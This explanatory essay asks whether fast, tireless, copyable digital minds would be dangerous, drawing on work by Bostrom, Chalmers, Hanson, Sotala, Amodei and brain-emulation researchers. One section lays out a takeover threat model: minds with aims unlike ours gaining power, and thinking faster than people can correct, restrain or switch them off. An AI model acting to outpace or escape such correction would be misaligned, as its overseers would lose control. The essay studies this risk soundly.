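# Would a digital brain that thinks at computer speed and never sleeps be dangerous?

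## What is a digital brain, and why might one be dangerous?

A digital brain is a mind that runs on a computer. It might be a detailed copy of one person's brain, or an AI with abilities as broad as a person's that was not copied from anyone. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, uses the term "digital mind" for both. The term leaves open whether such a mind is conscious. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets that question aside because a system whose outputs looked far more intelligent than ours would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

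Many people suspect that a digital mind would be dangerous, mostly because of how much thinking it could do. It could think faster than people, work without sleep, and set a thousand copies of itself to work on one hard problem. Nobody has yet copied a human brain into software, but trained digital minds are already in use, so the concern is no longer only about the far future.

### Copied brains and trained AI

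The copied kind goes by the name of whole brain emulation, or "upload". Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe the plan: scan the structure of a particular brain in detail, then build a software model so faithful that it behaves as that brain would. The word "emulation" comes from computing. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the inner workings that cause them. Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference in symbols. Write x(t) for the brain's state at time t, I for its inputs and O for its outputs:

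x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the brain if, given a matching starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if it also follows the same rule for updating its state, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Real brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, so tiny errors would grow and no model would track the original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which is that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original might well have done.

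Copying a brain into a computer doesn't require understanding how it produces thought. Engineers need a database of the brain's parts and their connections, and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares this to "porting" a program to a new machine. A programmer who knows the language can port software without knowing how it works, whereas writing an AI from scratch means designing the program.

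The leading AI systems of 2026, including Anthropic's Claude, are trained rather than copied from a brain. Developers train a model on a very large body of human work, then train it further to shape its character and how it carries out tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the process is closer to growing something than to building it. A brain emulation would start with one person's memories, habits and wants, whereas the developers of a trained AI have to find out what its training has left in it.

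Trained AI systems already resemble the digital brain people worry about in that operators can run many instances of one model day and night. Many of these instances work as AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps and use tools such as a browser or a code editor. Amodei expects that by about 2027 the hardware that trains a powerful model will be able to run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed on tasks that last hours, days or weeks. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His speed estimates are loose, ranging in the same essay from ten cognitive actions for each human one to "hundreds of times faster" than people.

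The *speed-up* of a digital mind is how many times faster than a human it thinks. *Subjective time* is time on the mind's own clock, so at a speed-up of 10, ten subjective hours pass in one ordinary hour. A *copy* is a second running instance of the same mind, which starts out identical and becomes less so as its experience differs. A *snapshot* is a saved state from which an operator can restart the mind any number of times.

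Holden Karnofsky writes in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* that a digital person could make hundreds of copies to try different approaches to a problem, keep the one that did best, and copy that one many times. The rest could retire to a pleasant virtual life and run very slowly, which would take little computing power. A copy that someone starts for one task and then ends or retires is a *short-lived copy*, which Hanson later called a "spur".

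### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so each generation of machines would build a smarter one. Chalmers calls this the intelligence explosion and distinguishes it from the speed explosion, an idea he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the falling price of computing, which he took to halve every four years. He then asked what would happen once machines joined the people who bring the price down. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and machine together, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on machine scientists. Then:

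dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac, with A = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173

In words, money buys machine researchers at the going price, and the price falls faster the more researchers there are. Putting the two together gives:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because growth depends on the square of c, the community becomes infinite in a finite time. This takes about 11 years if a year's spending would buy a tenth of the human community at the starting price (R = 0.1), and about 21.5 years at a tenth of that spending. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, since an infinity in science usually means that the equations have stopped applying. He still thought hundredfold growth within the 11 years very likely, and he compared the social effect to encountering relativity, aeroplanes, fusion bombs, lasers and computers in a single year.

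The number of machine scientists matters in these equations at least as much as the speed of each one, and Chalmers remarks that "population explosion" would suit part of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a version based on speed alone in 1996. If AIs do the work and computing speed doubles for every two subjective years of it, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules out infinite speed, but he sees little reason to think that human brains run anywhere near the physical limits.

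In a 1994 essay, Hanson asked what would follow if brain copying arrived while AI written from scratch was still too hard. A copy of an upload needs no childhood or schooling, so the population could grow as fast as factories could make hardware and someone would pay for it. Teams that worked well together might be copied whole. To a fast upload, the world would feel sluggish, and the Earth would feel large because messages would seem to take so long to arrive. Hanson also calculated that a human-shaped body to match such a mind, about 7 millimetres tall, could move some 260 times faster than ours.

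Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. It treated emulation as an engineering project and deliberately deferred questions about ethics and social consequences. Chalmers took up the consequences in 2010, and two years later Sotala surveyed the possible advantages of digital minds, including faster hardware, self-modification, copying and closer co-operation. In one of his modest examples, a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year.

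### Speed, numbers and quality

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) separates three ways in which a mind could far outdo ours.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *speed superintelligence* describes a mind that does what a typical human mind does, only much faster. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes Bostrom's example of an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain. Such a mind could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four hours at that speed are 40,000 subjective hours, or about four and a half years without a break. Bostrom adds that if a friend dropped a teacup, the mind could watch it fall for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. That is too long for a one-metre fall, which takes a little under half a second and would seem to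 last about an hour and a quarter. At a speed-up of a million, the mind could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a single working day.

The Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's definition of the term as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Adding members or organising them better improves the system, which does best on work that can be split into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares greater speed with greater numbers using the example of searching for a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only slightly sooner than one. Copies cannot divide up a *serial step*, which is any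 part of a task that must wait for an earlier part.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (*Quality superintelligence*). The difference is usually compared to the gap between people and other animals. A mouse could not match human thinking no matter how much extra time it had. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually be used to develop the other two, although each is initially good at different work.

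A brain copied into fast hardware would think faster than the original, and many copies could run at once, but neither change would make it more intelligent in kind. Under Chalmers's definitions, more speed with nothing else changed does not count as more intelligence. The worry about a fast, sleepless, copyable mind therefore applies even to a copy of someone of ordinary intelligence, given enough hardware.

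### The argument, step by step

Chalmers recommends setting out speculative arguments as premises and conclusions, because a critic then has to say which premise is wrong and what it costs to deny it. Treated that way, the suspicion looks something like this:

1. A digital mind works more hours than a person, thinks faster in each hour and exists in many copies.
2. So it gets far more done than people can.
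3. Its aims differ from ours.
4. Because it gets so much done, and so quickly, people cannot correct it in time.
5. So it does serious harm that nobody can stop.

Hours, speed, copies and output are all matters of ability, though in conversation people often jump from the second line to the fifth. With a speed-up of 10 and 100 copies, one clock hour contains 1,000 subjective hours of work, and working through the night adds more. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay that predates the book, argues that humans dominate the Earth through their brains and that brain power is arguably the main limit on the pace of civilisation. That is a reason to expect large effects from a large new supply of thinking, though Karnofsky expects that a world of digital people could turn out well or badly.

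The argument that a digital brain would be dangerous depends on a claim about its aims. Sotala sees the crucial risk in minds that have goals very different from humanity's and, as a group, more "optimization power" than humanity. He uses that term for the general ability to achieve one's goals, including through allies and resources. Amodei also separates ability from aims. He writes that a country of geniuses in a datacenter would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to, and that the key question is whether it would choose to.

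A digital brain could be dangerous without having hostile aims. Chalmers gives the example of a powerful system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and argues that people could not expect to survive alongside it in the long run. One hope is that a sufficiently capable mind might come to want good things of its own accord. Chalmers traces this hope to Kant, who held that a fully rational being would be moral. On Hume's view, a fully rational mind could want anything at all. Chalmers leans towards Hume without being certain. If Hume is right, we cannot tell what digital minds will try to do from how fast they think or how many there are.

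Even without dangerous aims of its own, a digital brain could be dangerous if it served people who had them. Amodei also considers a country of geniuses that is just as capable but perfectly obedient, which he compares to mercenaries, working for a terrorist, a dictator or a rogue company.

The last ingredient is that people cannot correct the mind, which means changing what it wants, restraining it or switching it off. A mind with bad aims is a manageable problem if people can stop it in time. Chalmers treats safety as two jobs, shaping what a system values and controlling its access to the world, so that a mistake in the first need not be fatal. Speed makes the second job harder. If a committee takes a week to reach a decision, a mind running 100 times faster than a human has almost two subjective years to prepare for it. Sandberg (2018), writing about faster computation in general, lists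 "various forms of loss of control" among its risks.

People could also gradually lose the ability to correct digital minds. Sotala thinks the debate has focused too much on a sudden takeoff, in which an AI becomes dominant before anyone can react. In one scenario he describes, digital minds stay fairly weak for years until an advance in hardware or software makes them much more powerful. In another, rival coalitions of digital minds hold one another in check until something upsets the balance.

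## Could a human brain run on a computer, and how fast would it think?

Nobody has yet built a faithful working copy of any brain, not even a worm's, though researchers in the field expect a human one eventually. Its speed would depend mostly on the hardware. The best-known human-sized model ran at 1/120 the speed of a living brain, while Hanson has written about copies that run up to a million times faster than people.

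An emulation needs recordings of what neurons do in a living brain, a map of how they connect, and a computer model built from both. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys progress on all three since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. The report uses a diary to illustrate the difference between a simulation and an emulation. A language model trained on a person's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

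*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a shorter summary of the same work, sets a minimum standard for brain emulation. An emulation must include at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume and follow an accurate map of the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. It must also distinguish types of cell and run on the timescale at which neurons fire. A model that meets the standard could still be a poor copy, because the standard doesn't measure how closely the model's behaviour matches the original's.

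### Recording a living brain

Neurons signal by firing, which means sending a brief electrical pulse along their length. Modellers need to know when each neuron fires and what sets it off. Researchers can record firing by pushing fine electrodes into the brain, but these damage the tissue they pass through. They can also genetically alter neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope, but microscopes can't image tissue far below the surface.

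Nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and the best recordings capture around half of them, for a few minutes, in worms held still. Researchers have recorded about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish, and about a million of the 70 million neurons in mice. These recordings usually take 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to capture each firing.

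In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) calculates that a full recording of a human brain would require reading 86 billion neurons 200 times a second, or 17.2 trillion readings a second. Filming a million neurons at 20 frames a second gives 20 million readings a second, so a full recording would need 860,000 times as many. Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, doesn't expect anyone to close that gap soon. He thinks modellers of large brains will have to infer what neurons do from their shape, connections and chemistry, an approach he calls speculative.

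The Stanford Digital Brain Project avoids surgery. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected over five years from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each. *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), a page by Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, describes scanners that locate activity to within a millimetre and sensors that time it to within a millisecond. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons, so scans at that scale combine the activity of many cells.

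The Stanford team hopes that a model trained to match both kinds of recording and people's behaviour will infer finer detail than either instrument can record, but nobody has shown that it will. Even if the model fully succeeded, scientists would have a very good predictor of brain activity, trained on many people at once, but no map of anyone's synapses. By the standard above, it would be a simulation, despite the name "digital twin".

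### Mapping the wiring

Making a connectome, a map of a brain's connections, destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people check the result, because the software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together.

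In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. A larger map, of a male fly, followed in September 2026. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. The male map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, still joined to the brain through an intact neck, so researchers can trace a signal from the eyes to the legs.

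The male map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, or about half an hour per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year. A mouse neuron has far more branches, and Schons reports that checking one can take 40 hours or more. If human neurons also took 40 hours each, checking all 86 billion would occupy 1.7 billion people for a year. Mapping a human brain therefore depends on automating the checking. A tracing program that Google Research released in 2025 cuts the human work by a factor of about 80. The non-profit E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart by giving each one its own combination of coloured protein labels.

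The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 per neuron for small animals today. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Schons estimates that once software does nearly all the checking, the first human map would cost about $100 billion at today's prices for microscopes and storage. The raw images would fill at least a zettabyte, or a billion one-terabyte drives. The largest piece of human brain anyone has mapped in this detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole.

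A wiring map also leaves a lot out. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, which determines how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a neuron fires. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists what the fly maps lack, including the delay and exact strength of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue with a gel until its synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. They can also stain for particular proteins, which recovers some of the chemistry.

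### What the fly models can do

Modellers have to fill these gaps with assumptions. Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly's brain in 2024 that uses about the simplest assumptions possible. Every neuron in it follows the same rule:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + input

V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting level and τ sets how quickly the voltage drifts back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Each time neuron j fires, it changes the input to neuron i by w × Aᵢⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i. The change is negative if j makes other neurons less likely to fire. The constant w is the same for the whole brain, and the modellers found it by trial and error.

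The simple model worked surprisingly well. When the researchers switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread in patterns that roughly matched recordings from real flies, and the model also reproduced the circuit for grooming. In flies, much of what the brain does seems to depend on its wiring. Mineault points out that fly brains differ little between individuals, whereas learning shapes much more of what a mammal's cortex does. The same method may therefore tell us less about a person's brain.

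In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu works, connected this model to a simulated body with 87 joints. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust builds up on them, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the connection. Every 15 milliseconds, software passes sensations from the body to the brain model and commands back to the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but the virtual fly uses only a handful of them. One pair controls steering, for example, and another type controls forward speed. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, turn these signals into leg movements. The team chose by hand how strongly each signal acts. The fly's visual neurons respond to what is in front of it, but they barely affect what it does.

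The virtual fly also doesn't learn, because the strengths of its synapses are fixed. It largely lacks hunger, hormones and mating state, which change how a real fly reacts to the same taste or smell. A human emulation with fixed synapses could at best hold a short conversation, and it could not form a lasting memory.

After the male map came out, hobbyists posted videos of fly brains playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault looked at the code behind several of them and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". In most cases, the connectome contributed little to the fly's behavior. The programmer of a fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained it so heavily on one song that it can't play any other.

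### From a fly to a person

Researchers have enough computer power to run the small models, but they lack the measurements they need to set the numbers in them. Schons notes that a chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, more than enough for a worm, and that a gaming computer can now run a whole fly brain.

Modellers simulating a whole human brain have so few measurements that they mostly have to guess. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, which also run AI models. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which cannot show individual neurons or synapses. They gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours.

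*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) went further, simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Its wiring also comes from MRI, and the program saves memory by recomputing synapses from a formula whenever it needs them. This works because a formula generated the wiring in the first place, but a particular person's synapses, shaped by decades of experience, would have to be stored individually.

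These runs show that a computer can handle something with as many parts as a human brain, but not that anyone knows how to arrange the parts so that the result thinks.

Schons expects a well-tested emulation of a fly or a young zebrafish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years. His budget for the human emulation depends on costs continuing to fall, because it is lower than his estimate for a first map of a human brain at today's prices. The Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that human emulation is probably a few decades away, but this isn't an independent forecast because one of its scientists helped write the 2025 report.

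The forecasts are for a generic human brain. Modellers will have to combine data from many people to get enough, so Schons doesn't expect the first emulations to have anyone's memories or personality. Copying a particular person would be harder still, and small errors in the model might change the person's character.

### How fast would it run on today's chips?

In 2026, one author used an AI model to help make a rough estimate of what a human emulation would need. The estimate assumes that the scientific problems have already been solved and that the emulation runs on chips like Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor.

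The number of chips depends mostly on memory. The estimate assumes 170 trillion synapses, and for each one the computer has to store its strength, what it connects to and how it has been changing. That comes to about 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing all of this would take about 44,000 chips. The estimate's central figure is lower, at about 20,000 chips, because it assumes programmers can delete the weakest synapses without harming the mind. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model. Schons also arrives at about 20,000 chips, for a model with very simple neurons.

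Speed depends on how quickly the chips can get through each step. A detailed brain model moves forward in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so it needs 10,000 steps for every second of the brain's time. At human speed, the computer has 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) for each one. If the emulation is to think N times faster than a person, the computer has:

time per step = 100/N microseconds

With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons, and updating them takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, each step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for the synapses and for sending signals between chips. At ten times human speed, each step lasts only 10 microseconds, which is too short to update the neurons. The emulation could therefore think at most about five times as fast as a person.

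At $2 an hour for each chip, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run. At five times human speed, that is $8,000 for each subjective hour of thought, compared with the $200 an hour a highly paid expert might charge. The supply of chips would also limit the number of copies. The estimate puts the world's supply of AI chips at the end of 2026 at about 40 million H100s' worth, which is enough for 2,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else, while a million copies would need 20 billion chips.

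The limit of five assumes a fixed number of chips. With twice as many, each chip would handle half as many neurons and finish in about 5.5 microseconds. Buying more chips would therefore increase the speed, until the chips spent most of their time waiting for signals from one another. On LineShine, a signal takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop across the network, which would use up the whole step at a speed-up of 100.

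A signal in a living brain takes time to travel from one neuron to the next, so a computer simulating the brain has some time to deliver the signal before it is due. In the model that Feng and colleagues built, the average signal is due about 76 steps after the neuron fires, but a few are due on the very next step, and those limit how fast the simulation can run. With enough money, it might be possible to run a simulated brain tens of times faster than a living one on today's machines, but running it thousands of times faster would need a different kind of computer.

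These estimates are generous compared with what anyone has achieved. A speed-up of 5 is 600 times faster than the Fudan run, which used simpler neurons and fewer synapses. Feng and colleagues sustained about 24 quadrillion calculations a second, only about 1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes they used. Brain models tend to leave processors idle because each neuron sends tiny messages to thousands of scattered places, so most of the time is spent moving data.

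### Where the much higher figures come from

Bostrom's example of a mind running at 10,000 times human speed assumes fast enough hardware. The step rule shows what that hardware would have to do. The last column below gives the distance light travels in one step, which is the furthest any signal could go in that time.

| Speed-up | Time per step | Distance light travels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 30 km |
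| 5 | 20 microseconds | 6 km |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | 300 m |
| 10,000 | 10 nanoseconds | 3 m |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 nanoseconds | 3 cm |

A data centre full of separate chips can't run a brain at 10,000 times human speed in this way. A compact machine a few metres across might, if its designers built it for the purpose and kept closely connected neurons near each other. The laws of physics don't forbid such a machine, but none exists.

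Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, argues that the cost of running an emulation would stay roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. A single processor can simulate thousands of neurons in turn. Doubling the number of processors halves the number of neurons each one simulates, so the brain runs twice as fast for twice the money. A subjective hour therefore costs about the same at any speed in this range. In the world Hanson describes, the typical emulation runs about 1,000 times faster than a person.

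Hanson's argument assumes hardware built for emulation, with a huge number of small processors running in parallel and connections fast enough to keep up with them. It does little to show how cheap that hardware would be. If cost rose in proportion to speed from the $8,000 figure above, a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person would cost $80 million per hour of real time. Computing would have to become thousands of times cheaper before his fast minds were practical.

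Some special-purpose hardware already runs small networks of artificial neurons far faster than biology. BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg University, uses small electronic circuits whose voltages rise and fall as a neuron's would, but about 1,000 times faster, instead of calculating those voltages step by step. One of its current chips has only 512 neuron circuits, though, and a human brain would need about 168 million such chips. Connecting them would bring back the delays between chips, and the chips would still need the measurements that nobody has.

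A much simpler model of the brain might also work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10¹⁵ calculations a second would probably be enough to match what a human brain can do. A single H100 has roughly that peak speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a detailed simulation would need about 10¹⁹, or 10,000 times more. If engineers could simplify an emulation so that it needed closer to 10¹⁵ and still have the same mind, it could be much faster and cheaper. Nobody knows how much of the biological detail they could leave out.

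### Trained AI is faster and cheaper

AI models trained on text already produce work much faster than people. A large model might write 100 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, so the model would finish it in 30 seconds. Someone typing at 40 words a minute would need 50 minutes just to type it. At the leading models' typical 2026 prices of $10 to $30 per million tokens, the memo would cost between 3 and 9 cents. If a person needed three hours to write the same memo, an emulation of that person running at five times human speed would need 36 minutes, and running it for that long would cost $24,000.

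Writing speed differs from speed of thought, because many models work through a problem in a long stretch of hidden text before they answer. A fast answer can also be wrong. But even if the model wrote ten times as much text as the memo needed, it would finish in five minutes for less than a dollar.

The gap arises because a language model runs through its network about once for each token, or 100 times a second in this example, while an emulation has to update its whole brain 10,000 times for every second of thought, including the parts that keep a body upright and breathing. The 20,000 chips that would run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each.

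Most people who have compared brain emulation with trained AI also expect trained AI to reach human-level ability first. Amodei's date for powerful AI, about 2027, is some twenty years earlier than Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars and train their models largely on text that people have already written. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. These researchers have to get their data from living animals and preserved tissue. AI could speed up parts of the work, such as tracing neurons. Schons doubts that it could speed up the whole process as much, because many steps are physical and have to happen in order, and the chemistry can't be rushed.

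For at least the next couple of decades, a digital brain that thinks much faster than people will almost certainly be a trained AI rather than an emulation of a human brain. Judging by the pace of AI research until then, Hanson expected in 2016 that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, so employers would mostly want copied people for a long time. AI has since improved far faster than that, while emulation is still at the stage of a fly that can't learn.

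## How much more could a mind do if it never slept?

A digital mind that worked around the clock would work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a person with a 40-hour job. If that person sleeps eight hours a night, 56 of the 128 extra hours come from going without sleep. The other 72 come from evenings, weekends and meals, when people are awake but not working. A person who worked every waking hour would work 112 hours a week, so the sleepless mind would have only 1.5 times as much time.

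### Hours, speed and copies

Write h for the hours a mind works each week, s for its speed-up and n for the number of copies. Together they do H subjective hours of work a week:

H = h × s × n

A mind that runs at five times human speed and never stops works 168 × 5 = 840 subjective hours a week. Fifty such minds work 42,000 hours a week, which equals about 1,050 human working weeks of 40 hours, or roughly 20 years of one person's full-time work. The table shows how much of this total depends on staying awake.

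| | Hours a week if it never sleeps | Hours a week if it sleeps a third of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One mind at human speed | 168 | 112 |
| One mind at 5 times human speed | 840 | 560 |
| 50 minds at 5 times human speed | 42,000 | 28,000 |

Sleep takes a third of the hours in every row. An owner whose digital minds needed sleep could make up the loss by running 75 of them instead of 50, or the same 50 at 7.5 times human speed. h cannot exceed 168, the number of hours in a week. Speed and copying are limited by how much hardware the owner can buy, and that limit is much higher and keeps rising. Running 50 emulations at five times human speed would take a million chips and cost $336 million a week, at the $40,000 an hour estimated earlier for each emulation, and another million chips would double the hours.

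A fast mind would also spend less real time asleep. At five times human speed, an eight-hour night takes 96 minutes. At 1,000 times, the typical speed in the world Hanson describes, it takes 29 seconds, and someone waiting for a reply might not notice. Sleep would raise the cost of each hour of the mind's work, but would hardly ever make the mind unavailable.

Employers already get round-the-clock work from people who sleep. A hospital that wants one nurse at a bedside at all times needs at least 4.2 nurses on 40-hour weeks. Counting only hours, a digital mind that never slept would give its owner the same coverage as a shift rota. But shifts also interrupt the work. Eight-hour shifts mean 21 handovers a week, and at each one somebody has to pass on what they know to a colleague who wasn't there. Even a person working alone may need a while each morning to get back into a hard problem.

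### What tiredness costs people

The formula also counts every hour as equally good. People do worse work in the later hours of a long day, and the damage builds up over days.

Researchers often measure alertness by having people respond as fast as they can whenever a signal appears, and count any response that takes longer than half a second as a lapse. In an experiment published in 2003, Van Dongen and colleagues studied 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. They randomly assigned some to spend four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, with no naps. The others went three nights without any sleep.

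Performance got steadily worse in the four-hour and six-hour groups. According to soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, after two weeks the six-hour sleepers lapsed about as often as people who had missed one whole night of sleep, and the four-hour sleepers about as often as people who had missed two. The four-hour sleepers did better at mental arithmetic, matching people who had missed one night.

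Lapses rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. Someone who is awake for 18 hours a day exceeds that limit by just over two hours each day, or about 30 hours in two weeks. The limit is close to the 16 waking hours assumed above, which suggests that a person can't gain much for long by staying up later. The volunteers were also poor judges of their own condition. Their sleepiness ratings went up at first but rose only slightly after that, while their test results kept getting worse.

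The general pattern was similar in other experiments. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), volunteers who spent three hours a night in bed lapsed more and more often over the week. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compared groups on 5 and 6.5 hours a night. Both got worse at the same rate in the first week. In the second, lapses in the 5-hour group rose more than two and a half times as fast as before, while the 6.5-hour group kept getting worse at about its earlier rate.

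Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence comes from American hospitals, where doctors in their first year of training often worked more than 24 hours at a stretch. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* (Barger, Ayas and colleagues, 2006) draws on 17,003 monthly reports from 2,737 of these interns. The long shifts lasted 32 hours on average. Interns reported a significant error caused by tiredness in 3.8% of months with no long shifts, 9.8% of months with one to four, and 16% of months with five or more.

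Working five or more long shifts in a month multiplied an intern's odds of reporting such an error by 7.5. The researchers compared different months for the same intern, so differences between careful and careless doctors can't explain the result. Average weekly hours rose only 43%, from 55.5 to 79.3, so more time with patients can't account for most of the increase in odds.

These figures probably overstate the effect. The survey asked interns whether tiredness had caused an error, and an intern who had just worked several 32-hour shifts would be inclined to say yes. The odds of an error that interns blamed on something else rose only by a factor of 1.4. Barger and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in intensive-care units, in which interns made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule than when their shifts stayed under 16 hours. The 36% is a better guide to the overall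 effect of long shifts, since the researchers assigned the schedules at random and counted serious errors of every kind.

Cutting doctors' hours has not always reduced errors. *Are Residents' Extended Shifts Associated With Adverse Events?*, a commentary published alongside the survey, describes conflicting earlier studies, some of which linked shorter hours to more complications and errors. One of these was about cross-coverage, in which a doctor looks after a colleague's patients. A likely explanation is that shorter shifts leave doctors less tired but mean more handovers. A mind that never tired could stay with the same patient for a month and avoid both problems.

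The size of that benefit depends on whom the tireless mind is compared with. All these studies compare tired people with rested ones, so they are good evidence that it would outperform an intern in the thirtieth hour of a shift. They don't show that it would do better, hour for hour, than someone who slept well and works from nine to five.

### Restarting a rested mind

A copied brain might tire just as the original did. Its owner could still get tireless work out of it, using a method that Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes in three steps:

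1. Save the emulation's state regularly, and find the snapshot at which it was working best.
2. Start a copy from that snapshot whenever a short task comes up.
3. Delete the copy when the task is done, and use the hardware for a fresh copy.

Every task would then get a worker at its best. In Hanson's imagined world, saving snapshots would be cheap enough for emulations to store one at least every five subjective minutes.

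Some tasks need more preparation than one good hour allows. For these, Shulman suggests letting the emulation learn what it needs, taking a new snapshot, and giving short pieces of the work to copies of it. Suppose an emulated lawyer spends ten hours reading the papers in a case. A snapshot taken then would preserve the lawyer's tiredness along with the knowledge, but the owner could let the lawyer sleep before taking it. If 100 copies then worked ten hours each, one eight-hour sleep would cover 1,000 hours of work, so sleep would take up less than 1% of the time even though the mind still needed it.

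Sotala mentions the more direct approach of editing the effects of boredom and fatigue out of the emulation's brain state. That requires knowing which changes in a brain are tiredness and which are memories, and the two may be hard to separate if sleep is part of how a brain stores what it has learned. An AI not copied from a brain might not need to have boredom at all.

Shulman thinks restarting might multiply an emulation's productivity "severalfold" on tasks that take less than about an hour, which looks optimistic. Eliminating sleep multiplies output by 1.5, so to triple it, the emulation would also have to be twice as productive at its peak as in an average waking hour. That may be true of inventing things or writing, where people have very good and very bad days. Shulman supports the claim partly with the sleep-restriction experiment and the survey of interns, but neither measured how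 far a rested person's ordinary hours fall below their best.

Hanson's spurs, or short-lived copies, are a variation on the same idea. An emulation makes them at the start of the workday, and they last until the workday ends. Many of their tasks would take about a subjective hour. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in a world of emulations, because they cut costs by a factor of two or three.

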